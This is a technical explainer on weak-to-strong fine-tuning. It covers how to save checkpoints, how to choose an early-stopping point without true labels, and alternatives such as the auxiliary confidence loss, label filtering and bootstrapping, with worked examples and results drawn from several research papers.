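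For a run of 7,800 steps, as in the chess experiments, a developer could save the first checkpoint at step 10 and multiply by 1.5 each time. That gives checkpoints at steps 10, 15, 23, 34, 51 and so on up to about 6,570, plus one at the last step, for a total of 18. If the 18 checkpoints were evenly spaced, the first would come at step 433, and a student that learns quickly could pass through its whole window before then. If the learning rate changes during the run, the developer should apply the factor to the sum of the learning rates so far instead of the step number.

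The later checkpoints are far apart, with over 2,000 steps between the last two before the end of training. If accuracy peaks there, the developer can repeat the run with more checkpoints around the peak, then score the chosen checkpoint on separate test questions.

Storage can also limit the number of checkpoints. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 18 full copies need about 2.5 terabytes. With LoRA, the developer needs to save only the added weights, which were 3% to 13% of the model's size in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In a pilot, the developer can avoid keeping the weights at every checkpoint by testing the student during training, saving only its answers, and rerunning the training to the chosen step.

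## Choosing when to stop without true labels

A developer who has saved a good range of checkpoints still has to pick one. Oracle early stopping needs an answer key, so in practice the developer needs a rule that uses few true labels or none. There are four main options:

| Rule | True labels needed for the real task | Extra cost | Usual reason for a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train for a fixed number of steps | None | None, or a pilot | The student learns faster or slower than expected |
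| Score checkpoints on held-out weak labels | None | Testing every checkpoint | The student gains agreement by copying mistakes |
| Score checkpoints on a small set of true labels | Hundreds or thousands | Labelling, and testing every checkpoint | Luck decides between close checkpoints |
| Watch the training run for a warning sign | None | Recording the student's answers during training | The sign doesn't appear, or has another cause |

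### Why weak labels can't settle the question

In the linear model, training pulls each weight towards a + e, the true coefficient plus the label error. The student's predictions depend on this sum, not on how it splits between a and e. In the original two-direction example, the slow direction had a + e = 0.5, all of it label error, and the best time to stop was t = 3.2. If all of it were the true coefficient instead, stopping at t = 3.2 would leave a total error of about 0.18, while training to the end would leave none.

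The two cases have the same weak labels, the same training loss, and the same student answers at every checkpoint, so no stopping rule based only on these can be right in both. A developer without true labels therefore has to assume something about the weak supervisor's errors, for example that they are random or that they resemble the errors on a task with known answers.

### A fixed budget

The simplest rule is to choose the number of steps before training and keep the last checkpoint. The number can come from a pilot run or habit. This rule requires no validation set, luck in test scores can't affect the choice, and the learning-rate schedule finishes as planned.

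The wider the useful window, the more the developer can misjudge how fast the student learns. In the original example, the window runs from t = 1.5 to 11.9. A budget of t = 4.2 is near its geometric midpoint, so the student can learn up to 2.8 times faster or slower than expected and still finish inside the window. When the student learned the label error four times as fast, the window ran only from t = 1.8 to 2.8. The safest budget is then about t = 2.2, and the developer can be wrong about the student's speed by a factor of only 1.25.

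Sometimes a developer can't stop training early. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned one of their models through OpenAI's commercial service, which didn't allow early stopping at the time. They approximated the service's settings in their other runs to make the results comparable. For 30 to 1,023 examples, this meant three epochs with one example per batch, so a run lasted 90 steps with 30 examples and 3,000 steps with 1,000. As the dataset grows, a default number of epochs can therefore train a student far past the point where more training is useful.

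### Held-out weak labels

Scoring checkpoints on weak labels takes three steps:

1. Have the supervisor label some examples that the student will not train on.
2. At each checkpoint, measure how often the student gives the same answer as the supervisor.
3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest agreement.

Developers often add a patience rule, which ends training when the score stops improving. Mallen and Belrose measured the student's ROC AUC every 50 steps, or every epoch if that was more frequent. They stopped training after four tests in a row failed to beat the best score by at least 0.01, then went back to the best checkpoint.

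The labels are easy to obtain, and testing takes little computation when answers are short. In a chess run of 7,800 steps, the student processes about 250,000 training examples. Testing 18 checkpoints on 2,000 puzzles each adds 36,000 predictions. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as making a prediction, so the tests add only about 5% to the run's total computation.

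This rule works well if the errors are random. Suppose the task has yes/no answers and each weak label is wrong with probability q, whatever the question. A student with accuracy A agrees with the label in two situations:

- The student and the label are both right, with probability A(1 − q).
- The student and the label are both wrong, with probability (1 − A)q. With only two possible answers, they must then be the same.

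Adding these gives

expected agreement = A(1 − q) + (1 − A)q = q + (1 − 2q)A.

If q is below one half, 1 − 2q is positive, so a more accurate checkpoint also has higher expected agreement. The developer can therefore rank the checkpoints correctly without any true labels.

Differences in accuracy between checkpoints look smaller when measured with weak labels. If those labels are wrong 30% of the time (q = 0.3), checkpoints with 80% and 76% accuracy have expected agreement with them of 62% and 60.4%, so a lead of 4 points becomes a lead of 1.6. Detecting the lead as reliably takes about six times as many weak labels as true ones, which is practical when a small model supplies them.

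The formula also assumes that the supervisor gets "yes" and "no" questions wrong equally often. Suppose half of the true answers are "yes", and the supervisor mislabels a random 40% of those but only a random 10% of the others. One checkpoint gets 90% of the "yes" questions and 70% of the "no" questions right, for an accuracy of 80%. Another gets 60% and 85% right, for an accuracy of 72.5%. The worse checkpoint has the higher expected agreement with the supervisor, 65% compared with 62%, because both it and the supervisor answer "no" too often.

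### When higher agreement means lower accuracy

The rule fails when the student learns the supervisor's mistakes, as it did between steps 2,000 and 6,000 in the earlier example. To compare such a case with the formula, take a supervisor that gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right, and two checkpoints of the same student:

| Checkpoint | Supervisor's 70 correct answers that the student keeps | Supervisor's 30 mistakes that the student corrects | Accuracy | Agreement |
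|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 61 | 19 | 80% | 72% |
| Later | 62 | 14 | 76% | 78% |

A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its agreement with the weak labels keeps the later one and loses four percentage points of accuracy. If the weak supervisor's errors were random but equally frequent, a student with 80% accuracy would agree with 62% of the labels on average, rather than 72%. The extra ten points of agreement come from mistakes the student shares with the supervisor.

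On a yes/no task, accuracy and agreement are linked by

accuracy + agreement = 2 × (share of questions both get right) + (supervisor's error rate).

Early in training, the student learns to give more of the supervisor's correct answers, so the first term on the right grows and both agreement and accuracy can rise. Once that term levels off, the right-hand side is constant, and each further point of agreement lowers accuracy by a point. Rising agreement therefore goes from a good sign to a bad one, and the agreement curve doesn't show when.

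Scoring checkpoints on more held-out weak labels doesn't help, because it only measures agreement with the weak supervisor more precisely. Removing the wrong labels before scoring doesn't help either, though they can sometimes be identified accurately. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label was correct. On multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels it selected were right, even though the supervisor answered only 52.6% of the test questions correctly. They used the selected labels for training, not for scoring checkpoints.

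Suppose the filter is perfect and leaves only the 70 questions that the supervisor got right. The later checkpoint now scores higher, with 62 correct answers to the earlier checkpoint's 61. Such a set measures how many of the supervisor's correct answers the student has kept, but it can't show whether the student copies mistakes, because the supervisor made none on these questions. To detect copying, the developer needs questions that the supervisor got wrong, along with their correct answers.

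Stopping when agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate student. A perfect student would agree with this supervisor on exactly 70 of the 100 questions, but so would many imperfect ones. For example, a student that keeps 60 of the supervisor's correct answers, repeats 10 of its mistakes and corrects the other 20 has 80% accuracy, while one that keeps 53, repeats 17 and corrects 13 has 66%.

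The rule still captured about a third of the oracle gain on the OpenAI language tasks, probably because some drops in accuracy, such as those from unstable training, also reduced agreement. EleutherAI, which used the same rule, concluded that weak-to-strong training needs a validation signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### A small set of true labels

A few hundred true labels can show which checkpoint is best in cases where no number of weak labels can. The developer draws questions at random from the real task, pays experts to answer them carefully, and scores every checkpoint on the same set. The candidates should include the student before fine-tuning, because Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on chess with a much weaker supervisor sometimes made the model worse.

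The main problem is sampling error. When answers are marked right or wrong, an accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). At 80% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, it is 0.9 points.

Comparing checkpoints on the same questions is more precise than these figures suggest. Two checkpoints of one student get mostly the same questions right, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the difference almost unchanged. Only the questions on which exactly one of them is right affect the comparison. Suppose the true accuracies are 80% and 76%, and the checkpoints differ on 10% of questions. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

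| True labels | One checkpoint's score | Difference, each checkpoint tested on its own questions | Difference, both tested on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

When both checkpoints answer the same 200 questions, the better one scores higher about 95% of the time. If each answered a different set of 200, this would fall to a little over 80%. A one-point difference would still be hard to detect with shared questions, but choosing the worse checkpoint would then lose only one point.

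Luck matters more when there are many checkpoints to choose from. In the earlier example of 20 equally good checkpoints, using only 200 questions increases the apparent gain from chance from 1.3 points to about 2.9. A developer with 200 true labels should therefore be cautious about choosing a checkpoint that scores much higher than its neighbours.

A guarantee requires even more labels. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a measured average is likely to be from its true value. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used it with a small labelled set to limit the share of wrong labels that passed their filter, and it also applies to accuracy. With 200 labels, a developer who chose one checkpoint beforehand can be 95% sure that its true accuracy is no more than 8.7 points below its measured accuracy. With 2,000 labels, the margin is 2.7 points. If the developer chooses among 20 checkpoints, the margins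 grow to 12.2 and 3.9 points.

### Getting more from each true label

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can reduce the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs from the same starting model on 500 programming tasks. With one attempt per task at each checkpoint, the difference between the runs was 1.7 times its standard error, which is weak evidence. After averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 times its standard error. Most of the noise came from the models solving a task on one attempt and failing it on another.

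For early stopping, this means saving checkpoints in small clusters and comparing the clusters' averages. Each cluster must be much shorter than the useful window, or averaging will blur the peak. Averaging also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. Wang points out that this kind of error doesn't show up in a training curve at all, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. A smooth curve therefore doesn't prove that the peak would be in the same place with new questions.

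If the student writes out its answers, the developer can also sample several answers per question. In an example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of a model's score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Sampling more answers can't reduce the variance by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

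Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. A developer who turns 50 multiple-choice questions into 200 yes/no questions may therefore gain little information.

The labels must also be right. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) cites evidence that people who have or are pursuing PhDs can get up to 40% of hard science questions wrong. If the experts' mistakes are random, they only shrink the differences between checkpoints, by the same factor 1 − 2q as before. But if the experts make the same systematic mistakes as the supervisor, a student that copies those mistakes will score higher on their labels.

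### Would the true labels be better spent on training?

A developer who has true labels could train on them instead of using them to decide when to stop. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Weaker Than You Think*, which studied language models trained on labels from weak sources such as keyword rules. Earlier papers had reported impressive results for many methods of coping with such labels, but the methods needed correctly labelled validation data to choose among models. Fine-tuning on those validation examples made better use of them. When the team added this step to every method, the more complicated methods lost most of their advantage, even with only five correct examples per class.

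Mallen and Belrose studied a closely related question for weak-to-strong students. They assumed that a weak label cost a tenth as much as a true one and looked for the best way to spend a fixed budget, with validation labels counted as part of the cost. The student trained on weak labels first and then on true ones. The table gives the best mixture they found at each budget, averaged over three yes/no datasets:

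| Budget, in true labels | Share of labels that were weak | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At the smallest of these budgets, about 650 weak labels were more useful than any mixture that included true labels. At a budget of 257, the best mixture was roughly 135 true labels and 1,200 weak ones. At a budget of 4,097, weak labels were no longer worth buying.

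For very small budgets, these results seem to conflict with *Weaker Than You Think*, but much of the difference comes from how the two papers priced labels. In Mallen and Belrose's setup, each true label the developer bought meant ten fewer weak labels. *Weaker Than You Think* took the weak labels as given and considered only how to use the correct ones. A developer whose supervisor is a small model is usually in the second situation, since extra weak labels cost almost nothing.

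Neither experiment directly shows whether a developer with 200 true labels would help a large weak-to-strong student more by using them to decide when to stop training on weak labels or by training on them afterwards. Mallen and Belrose stopped each stage using validation labels of the same kind as its training labels, so they never used true labels to stop training on weak ones. Their results do suggest that training on true labels helps more as students get larger. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, training on 256 or 1,024 true labels didn't reliably bring out what an 8-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but it brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. In the OpenAI experiments, large students were also the ones that lost accuracy late in training. Developers with large students may therefore have the greatest need for a good stopping point, but also gain the most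 from training on the true labels instead.

A sensible approach is to use half of the true labels to choose a checkpoint, fine-tune a copy of that checkpoint on the same half, and compare the two students on the other half. With 200 labels in total, the developer will be able to detect only a large difference. If there are too few labels for even this comparison, the evidence from *Weaker Than You Think* favours using them for training.

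True labels can also enter an experiment unnoticed. Mallen and Belrose chose their learning rates using true labels from two datasets, including BoolQ, which was also one of the tasks they studied. The learning rate affects when a student starts to copy mistakes, so a stopping rule that works at a rate chosen this way still depends indirectly on true labels.

### Signals from the training run

The remaining option is to look for a change in the student's behaviour when it moves from learning the task to fitting wrong labels. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024) propose such a rule, called Label Wave, in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*:

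1. After each epoch, record the student's answer to every training example.
2. Count how many answers have changed since the previous epoch.
3. Smooth the counts by averaging over a few epochs.
4. Stop when the smoothed count reaches its first low point and starts to rise.

The network's answers change a lot while it learns the main patterns, then settle down. When it begins to fit mislabelled examples, it abandons answers it had settled on, and the number of changes rises again. Yuan, Feng and Liu found that this number was typically lowest just before the network fitted the wrong labels heavily. Label Wave also improved the results of existing methods for training on noisy labels.

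The rule suits the pattern that Tänzer and colleagues saw in BERT, where little changed for several epochs between learning the task and memorizing random errors. It is harder to apply to most weak-to-strong runs because they are so short, and a student that trains for one epoch has no earlier epoch to compare with. The developer could instead record the student's answers to a fixed set of 2,000 training examples every 100 steps, but that different procedure would need its own test. Burns and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Mallen and Belrose all used fixed training budgets or validation sets instead.

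Systematic errors pose a deeper problem, because in the linear model the total movement of the weights has no low point to detect. Ignoring its sign, the speed at which a weight changes is r(a + e)exp(−rt), which falls from the start whether the direction carries the task or label error. In the original example, the fast weight moves at exp(−t) and the slow one at 0.025 × exp(−0.05t). Further training does more harm than good after t = 3.2, but both weights keep slowing down past that point.

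The curve bends at about t = 3.9, when the slow weight starts moving faster than the other weight and the total movement begins to decline much more gradually. This is close to the best stopping time, but the bend would be in the same place if the slow direction carried part of the task, and stopping there would then be a mistake. A rise in the count has a similar weakness, because a student that has just learned a harder part of the task also changes many answers.

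Some signals test whether the student's answers are consistent with each other. On a task where the student compares two replies, a developer can swap their order and check that the student still prefers the same one. Wen and colleagues' autonomous agents found a method that used this check as a training signal. It rewarded a student for being confident and consistent on 200 unlabelled examples at a time, and reached a PGR of 0.93 on the chat-preference task. The method had several other parts, so the score doesn't show how useful the check would be for choosing checkpoints.

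Inconsistency can reveal a student that is guessing or unstable, but not one that has learned a consistent mistake. If the supervisor favours long replies and the student copies this, the student will prefer the longer reply whichever order the two are shown in, and so pass the consistency test.

### Using easier tasks with known answers

Many hard tasks are related to easier ones whose answers people can check. A developer could find a good stopping rule on an easier task and apply it to the hard one. The developer might transfer a number of steps, a threshold for a training signal, or a model that grades answers. The pilot described earlier is a version of this approach, which works only if students learn the task and the supervisor's errors in a similar order on both tasks.

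Burns and colleagues trained students on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles of all levels. Compared with their performance before fine-tuning, the students improved on average, and often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training set. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse. A developer who could check only the easy puzzles would have seen steady progress and had no reason to stop.

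It may also be hard to tell which questions are easy. Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rank questions by difficulty. Its rankings matched other measures fairly well on reasoning tasks but poorly on some language tasks, where it tended to rate longer questions as harder. Some of these longer questions were probably easier for small models, because the extra text gave them more context.

A grader may transfer from easy problems to hard ones better than a stopping step does. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to judge solutions to the three easier levels of a competition mathematics dataset, then used them to judge solutions at the two hardest levels. The graders helped pick good solutions at the hard levels. On a test covering all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% accuracy when a grader weighed 1,024 attempts at each problem,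 and 46.0% with a simple majority vote over 256 attempts.

To choose a stopping point, the developer would have such a grader score each checkpoint's answers to the hard questions and keep the checkpoint with the highest average. This task is harder than the one Sun and colleagues gave their grader, which compared solutions to the same problem, so its errors could partly cancel out in the vote. A student that has learned the supervisor's mistakes makes the same kind of error on many problems. If the grader misses that kind of error, the average scores will be too high for the checkpoints the developer wants to avoid. The grader should therefore learn from true labels rather than the supervisor's.

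The format of the task seems to matter a great deal. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their filter on one set of multiple-choice questions, and it worked well on five others. It got worse when they moved it to a different format, such as from multiple choice to chess. Harder questions can also be a problem, even in the same format. After the filter was trained on a standard mathematics dataset, only 69% of the labels it selected for a set of olympiad-level problems were right.

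Whole training methods also transfer unevenly. When Anthropic applied the autonomous agents' second-best method, developed on chat preferences, to other tasks, it had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that the method relied on the strong model's answers from before fine-tuning, which were much less accurate on code. For the same reason, a stopping rule that works because the student already knows an easy task well may stop training too soon on a task the student still has to learn.

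Easy tasks with true labels are also an alternative to weak supervision. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, a model that saw third-grade problems in its prompt did almost as well on college-level questions as one that saw college-level problems. A developer who has such labels should compare the weakly supervised student with one trained only on the easy tasks and their true labels.

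Before relying on a stopping rule chosen on easier tasks, the developer can check whether it transfers among them. With five tasks whose answers can be checked, they choose the rule on four, apply it to the fifth without looking at the answers, and then measure how much accuracy it lost compared with the best checkpoint and gained compared with the last. They repeat this until each task has been left out once. The result for the hardest task is the most informative, because the real task is also harder than the ones used to choose the rule. If the rule does worse there than training to the end, the developer should keep the last checkpoint on the real task or pay for true labels.

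## Changing the loss or the labels instead of stopping early

A developer who can't find a reliable stopping rule can change the training so that later steps do less damage. They can change the loss so that the student can keep its answer when the weak label contradicts it, or they can remove or replace doubtful labels before the student learns from them. Both methods have settings to choose, and a bad setting can reduce accuracy as much as a bad stopping point.

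### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for agreeing with its own answers. For a yes/no task, it is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which is lowest when the student's probability matches the target. The student's own answer is its current probability of "yes" rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much that answer counts. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a mixed target:

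target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer.

Suppose the student currently answers "yes". The table shows the probability of "yes" that it then trains towards:

| Weak label | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (probably yes) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 (probably no) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0 (certainly no) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With α = 0, the second and third labels push the student towards "no". With α = 0.75, even a weak label of 0 can't push the student below 75%, so it keeps its answer unless training on other examples changes it.

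At the start of training, the student's answers may be little better than guesses, and rewarding it for repeating them would be harmful. Burns and colleagues therefore raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. In a 1,000-step run with a maximum of 0.75, a weak label of 0.3 stops pulling a "yes" answer towards "no" at about step 76, when α reaches 0.29. If the student has learned the task by then but not the supervisor's mistakes, the new loss protects what it has learned, so the length of the warm-up matters for the same reason as the choice of stopping point.

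They also adjusted the rounding. They counted the half of each batch with the highest probabilities as "yes" and the rest as "no", instead of rounding at 50%, so that the student can't drift towards giving the same answer to everything. This assumes that half of the true answers are "yes", as was roughly the case in their datasets. For other datasets, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions. The adjustment usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few cases. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out tasks such as writing solutions to mathematics problems.

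### How much the confidence loss gained

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Small students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning. On some datasets it didn't help or did harm, for example where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

The confidence loss made the choice of stopping point matter less. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, choosing the checkpoint with true labels instead of weak ones added about 15 PGR points under ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. All of these students used early stopping on held-out weak labels, so the experiment tested the two methods together and doesn't show how well the confidence loss would do if the developer kept the last checkpoint.

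The new loss added about 55 points in the most favourable pairing, whereas perfect stopping typically added 15 for large gaps, so the loss probably does more than preserve the best checkpoint of an ordinary run. Wrong labels hold the student back during ordinary fine-tuning even while its accuracy is rising, and the new loss lets it disregard some of them and keep learning from the rest. The agreement figures fit this explanation, because the loss reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong.

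The developer still has to choose α and the warm-up. Burns and colleagues tuned the settings of their methods on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets, then used the same settings for the full GPT-4 model and the other datasets. Settings chosen on tasks with known answers can therefore work on other tasks, at least among yes/no language tasks.

Other methods worked better for the other two kinds of task. On reward modelling, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. Adding oracle early stopping raised PGR further, to about 0.3 to 0.4, so the extra training stage had not removed the late decline in accuracy.

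Stronger weight decay, dropout, LoRA, and averaging the model's weights over training are common ways to limit overfitting, but none of them helped in preliminary tests. The failure of weight decay is surprising because, in the linear model, penalizing large weights has much the same effect as stopping early. The team did not tune these methods carefully. They also note that their students were fairly bad at imitating the supervisor to begin with, and that regularization might matter more for students that imitate well.

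### Earlier methods from image classification

The idea of holding a model to its early answers is older than weak-to-strong experiments. Liu, Razavian and colleagues proposed early-learning regularization in 2020 for image classifiers with noisy labels. The program keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each training example, and the loss rewards the model for staying close to it. For a yes/no task, the loss is

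loss = CE(model, label) + λ log(1 − s), with s = pt + (1 − p)(1 − t).

Here p is the model's current probability of "yes", t is the running average, and s is the chance that an answer drawn from p would match one drawn from t. A higher s lowers the loss, and λ sets how strongly.

Suppose p and t are both 0.9 and the label is wrongly "no". The label pulls the model's score for "yes" down with a strength of p = 0.9, while the added term pulls it up with a strength of λ(2p − 1)/2 = 0.4λ. The two balance at λ = 2.25, and with a larger λ the model keeps its answer. If p and t are only 0.6, the balance point rises to λ = 6, so a model that is still unsure will follow the wrong label more easily. The developer has to choose λ and how quickly the running average discounts old predictions, instead of choosing an epoch.

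Liu and colleagues reported results comparable to those of the best methods of the time on standard image benchmarks. Their method suits runs with many epochs, because it averages the model's repeated predictions for the same example. A weak-to-strong student that trains for one epoch makes only one prediction per example, so there is nothing to average. The confidence loss avoids this problem by using only the student's current answer.

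Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, kept early stopping but applied it to different layers at different times, because they had found that wrong labels damage a network's later layers more than its earlier ones. Their method, progressive early stopping, trains the early layers for longest, then freezes them and trains the later layers for fewer epochs. It gave better and more stable results than stopping the whole network at once, but the developer has to choose a training time for each group of layers instead of a single stopping point.

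An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that something similar may happen in language models. They fine-tuned students on weak labels, then used true labels to train a new linear classifier on the students' final internal activations. Its average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks was 78%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. The new classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers. So a student that has copied some of its supervisor's mistakes can still have learned useful internal representations, and a developer with some true labels may be able to use them by training only a new classifier.

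### Filtering the weak labels

A developer can also remove the labels most likely to be wrong, without changing the loss. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when label accuracy was around 60% but stopped being useful at around 70% to 80%. Many of the discarded labels were correct.

Shi and colleagues filtered worked solutions to mathematics problems and then tried to recover the discarded problems. Their method has two stages:

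1. The supervisor answers each problem ten times, reasoning step by step. Its most common final answer becomes the label, and the share of attempts that gave this answer is its confidence. The student trains only on problems where the confidence reaches a threshold.
2. The trained student answers the discarded problems in the same way. Its confident answers join the first set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on both.

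The first stage produced most of the gain in the GSM8K results described earlier. On MATH, the choice of threshold mattered a great deal. The table gives the percentage of 500 test problems solved after the first stage:

| Confidence threshold | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek 67B |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 |
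| *Supervisor's own score* | *23.8* | *11.4* |
| *Trained on true labels* | *33.2* | *19.6* |

The best threshold for Llama 3 was 70%, which would have made DeepSeek slightly worse than no filter. With a threshold of 100%, the Llama student solved 22.6%, less than its supervisor. A developer without true labels would have as much trouble choosing this threshold as choosing a stopping point.

A strict filter hurts the student because the supervisor is most consistent on easy problems. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student had cleaner labels but learned little about the hard problems on the test.

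The second stage brings some of those problems back. It raised the best MATH score from 34.4% to 35.2% for Llama 3 and from 21.2% to 21.8% for DeepSeek. These gains are only four and three problems out of 500, and each score is the best from a range of thresholds, so they could be due to luck. On the full test of 5,000 problems, the DeepSeek student that had scored 21.8% scored 20.9%, still slightly better than the 20.1% of the model trained on true labels.

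The gains were smaller on SciQ, a set of science questions that the team treated as a classification task. The two stages together raised one student's accuracy from 87.3% to 87.9% and a larger student's from 88.6% to 89.7%.

All the student models in the mathematics experiments trained for two epochs, and the team did not compare filtering with early stopping. Filtering should reduce the late decline because it leaves fewer mistakes to learn, but one can't tell from the final scores whether any decline remains. Filtering also requires two thresholds instead of one stopping point, ten answers per problem, and a second round of fine-tuning.

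Unlike a filter based on repeated answers, the activation-based filter from Uzunoğlu and colleagues can reject a mistake that the supervisor makes every time, but it has the transfer problems described earlier.

### Relabelling through intermediate models

Another way to get better labels is to increase the size of the student in steps. In what Burns and colleagues call bootstrapping, the weak supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels new examples for an even larger one, and so on up to the final student. On chess, they used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. With bootstrapping, the students' accuracy kept rising as the gap between student and supervisor widened, instead of levelling off as it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

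Bootstrapping might also reduce the need for early stopping, because it only pairs students with supervisors close to them in size, and on reward modelling such students usually improved until the end of training. But in preliminary tests it brought no improvement on reward modelling and only small improvements on the language tasks. Each model can pass on its supervisor's mistakes to the next, so the final student can repeat many of those mistakes even if no run declines late in training. The developer also has to choose the number and sizes of the intermediate models.

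### When the student is wrong too

The confidence loss, early-learning regularization and the second stage of filtering treat the student's own answers as evidence. If the student has already learned a systematic error, these methods reinforce it.

Suppose a supervisor usually labels correct answers to long prompts "incorrect", and a student has learned to do the same. The student then sees such an answer that the supervisor has labelled "correct". Ordinary training would push the student towards the right judgement. With the confidence loss at α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, so the student trains towards "incorrect" even though the label is right. When the supervisor makes its usual mistake, the target is 0, so the loss doesn't protect the student from that mistake either.

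Burns and colleagues also tried the confidence loss on the prompts that ended with the weak label. It recovered only about 5% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 80% on the original tasks, though it did better than ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks. Presumably many students had learned to copy the weak label before the warm-up ended, so they then held on to the supervisor's answers.

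Repeated sampling has a similar weakness. If the supervisor misunderstands a type of problem, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, and that answer passes the strictest filter. Accepting the student's answers unchecked can also lower accuracy. When Shi and colleagues put all the discarded GSM8K problems back with the student's answers, accuracy fell by up to 1.2 points in three of four comparisons and stayed the same in the fourth. With the filter, it rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

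Whether a student's own answers deserve this trust depends on how the supervisor's mistakes relate to its correct labels. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) analyse this in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A student will correct a mistake if it can't fit the wrong label without getting other examples wrong. For instance, if most paraphrases of a mislabelled review have correct labels, a student that treats paraphrases alike has to contradict either the one wrong label or the many right ones. For a student that is fully consistent in this way, their result simplifies, under certain conditions, to

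student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + supervisor's error × (1 − 1.5c),

where c measures how well paraphrases connect the mislabelled examples to the correctly labelled ones.

They tested the theory on film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. These were the error rates on reviews that the rule could label:

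| True label | Supervisor's error | Estimated c | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

For positive reviews, the student's answers differed from 29% of the weak labels, so the formula limits its error rate to 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.75), or about 37%. That is above the supervisor's error rate, so the theory doesn't guarantee an improvement, and there was none. For negative reviews, the limit is below the supervisor's error rate, and the student corrected most of the mistakes. A method that relied on this student's answers would therefore preserve good corrections on negative reviews and reinforce errors on positive ones. A student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule exactly, and its answers would then have added nothing to the weak labels.

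The timing of the confidence loss also matters. In the earlier example, the student had corrected 15 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes at step 2,000 but only 5 at step 6,000. A confidence loss that reaches full strength near step 2,000 can protect most of the 15 corrections, while one that reaches it at step 6,000 protects only 5 and makes the other 35 mistakes harder to undo. A 20% warm-up in a run of 7,800 steps would end at step 1,560, which is early enough for this student but too late for one that learns the errors several times as fast. A developer can check the warm-up length in a pilot by measuring the correction rate when the warm-up ends. If the rate has fallen well below its peak, the warm-up should be shorter. If the rate never rose much above chance, the student has few corrections to protect, and better labels are likely to help more than a different loss.
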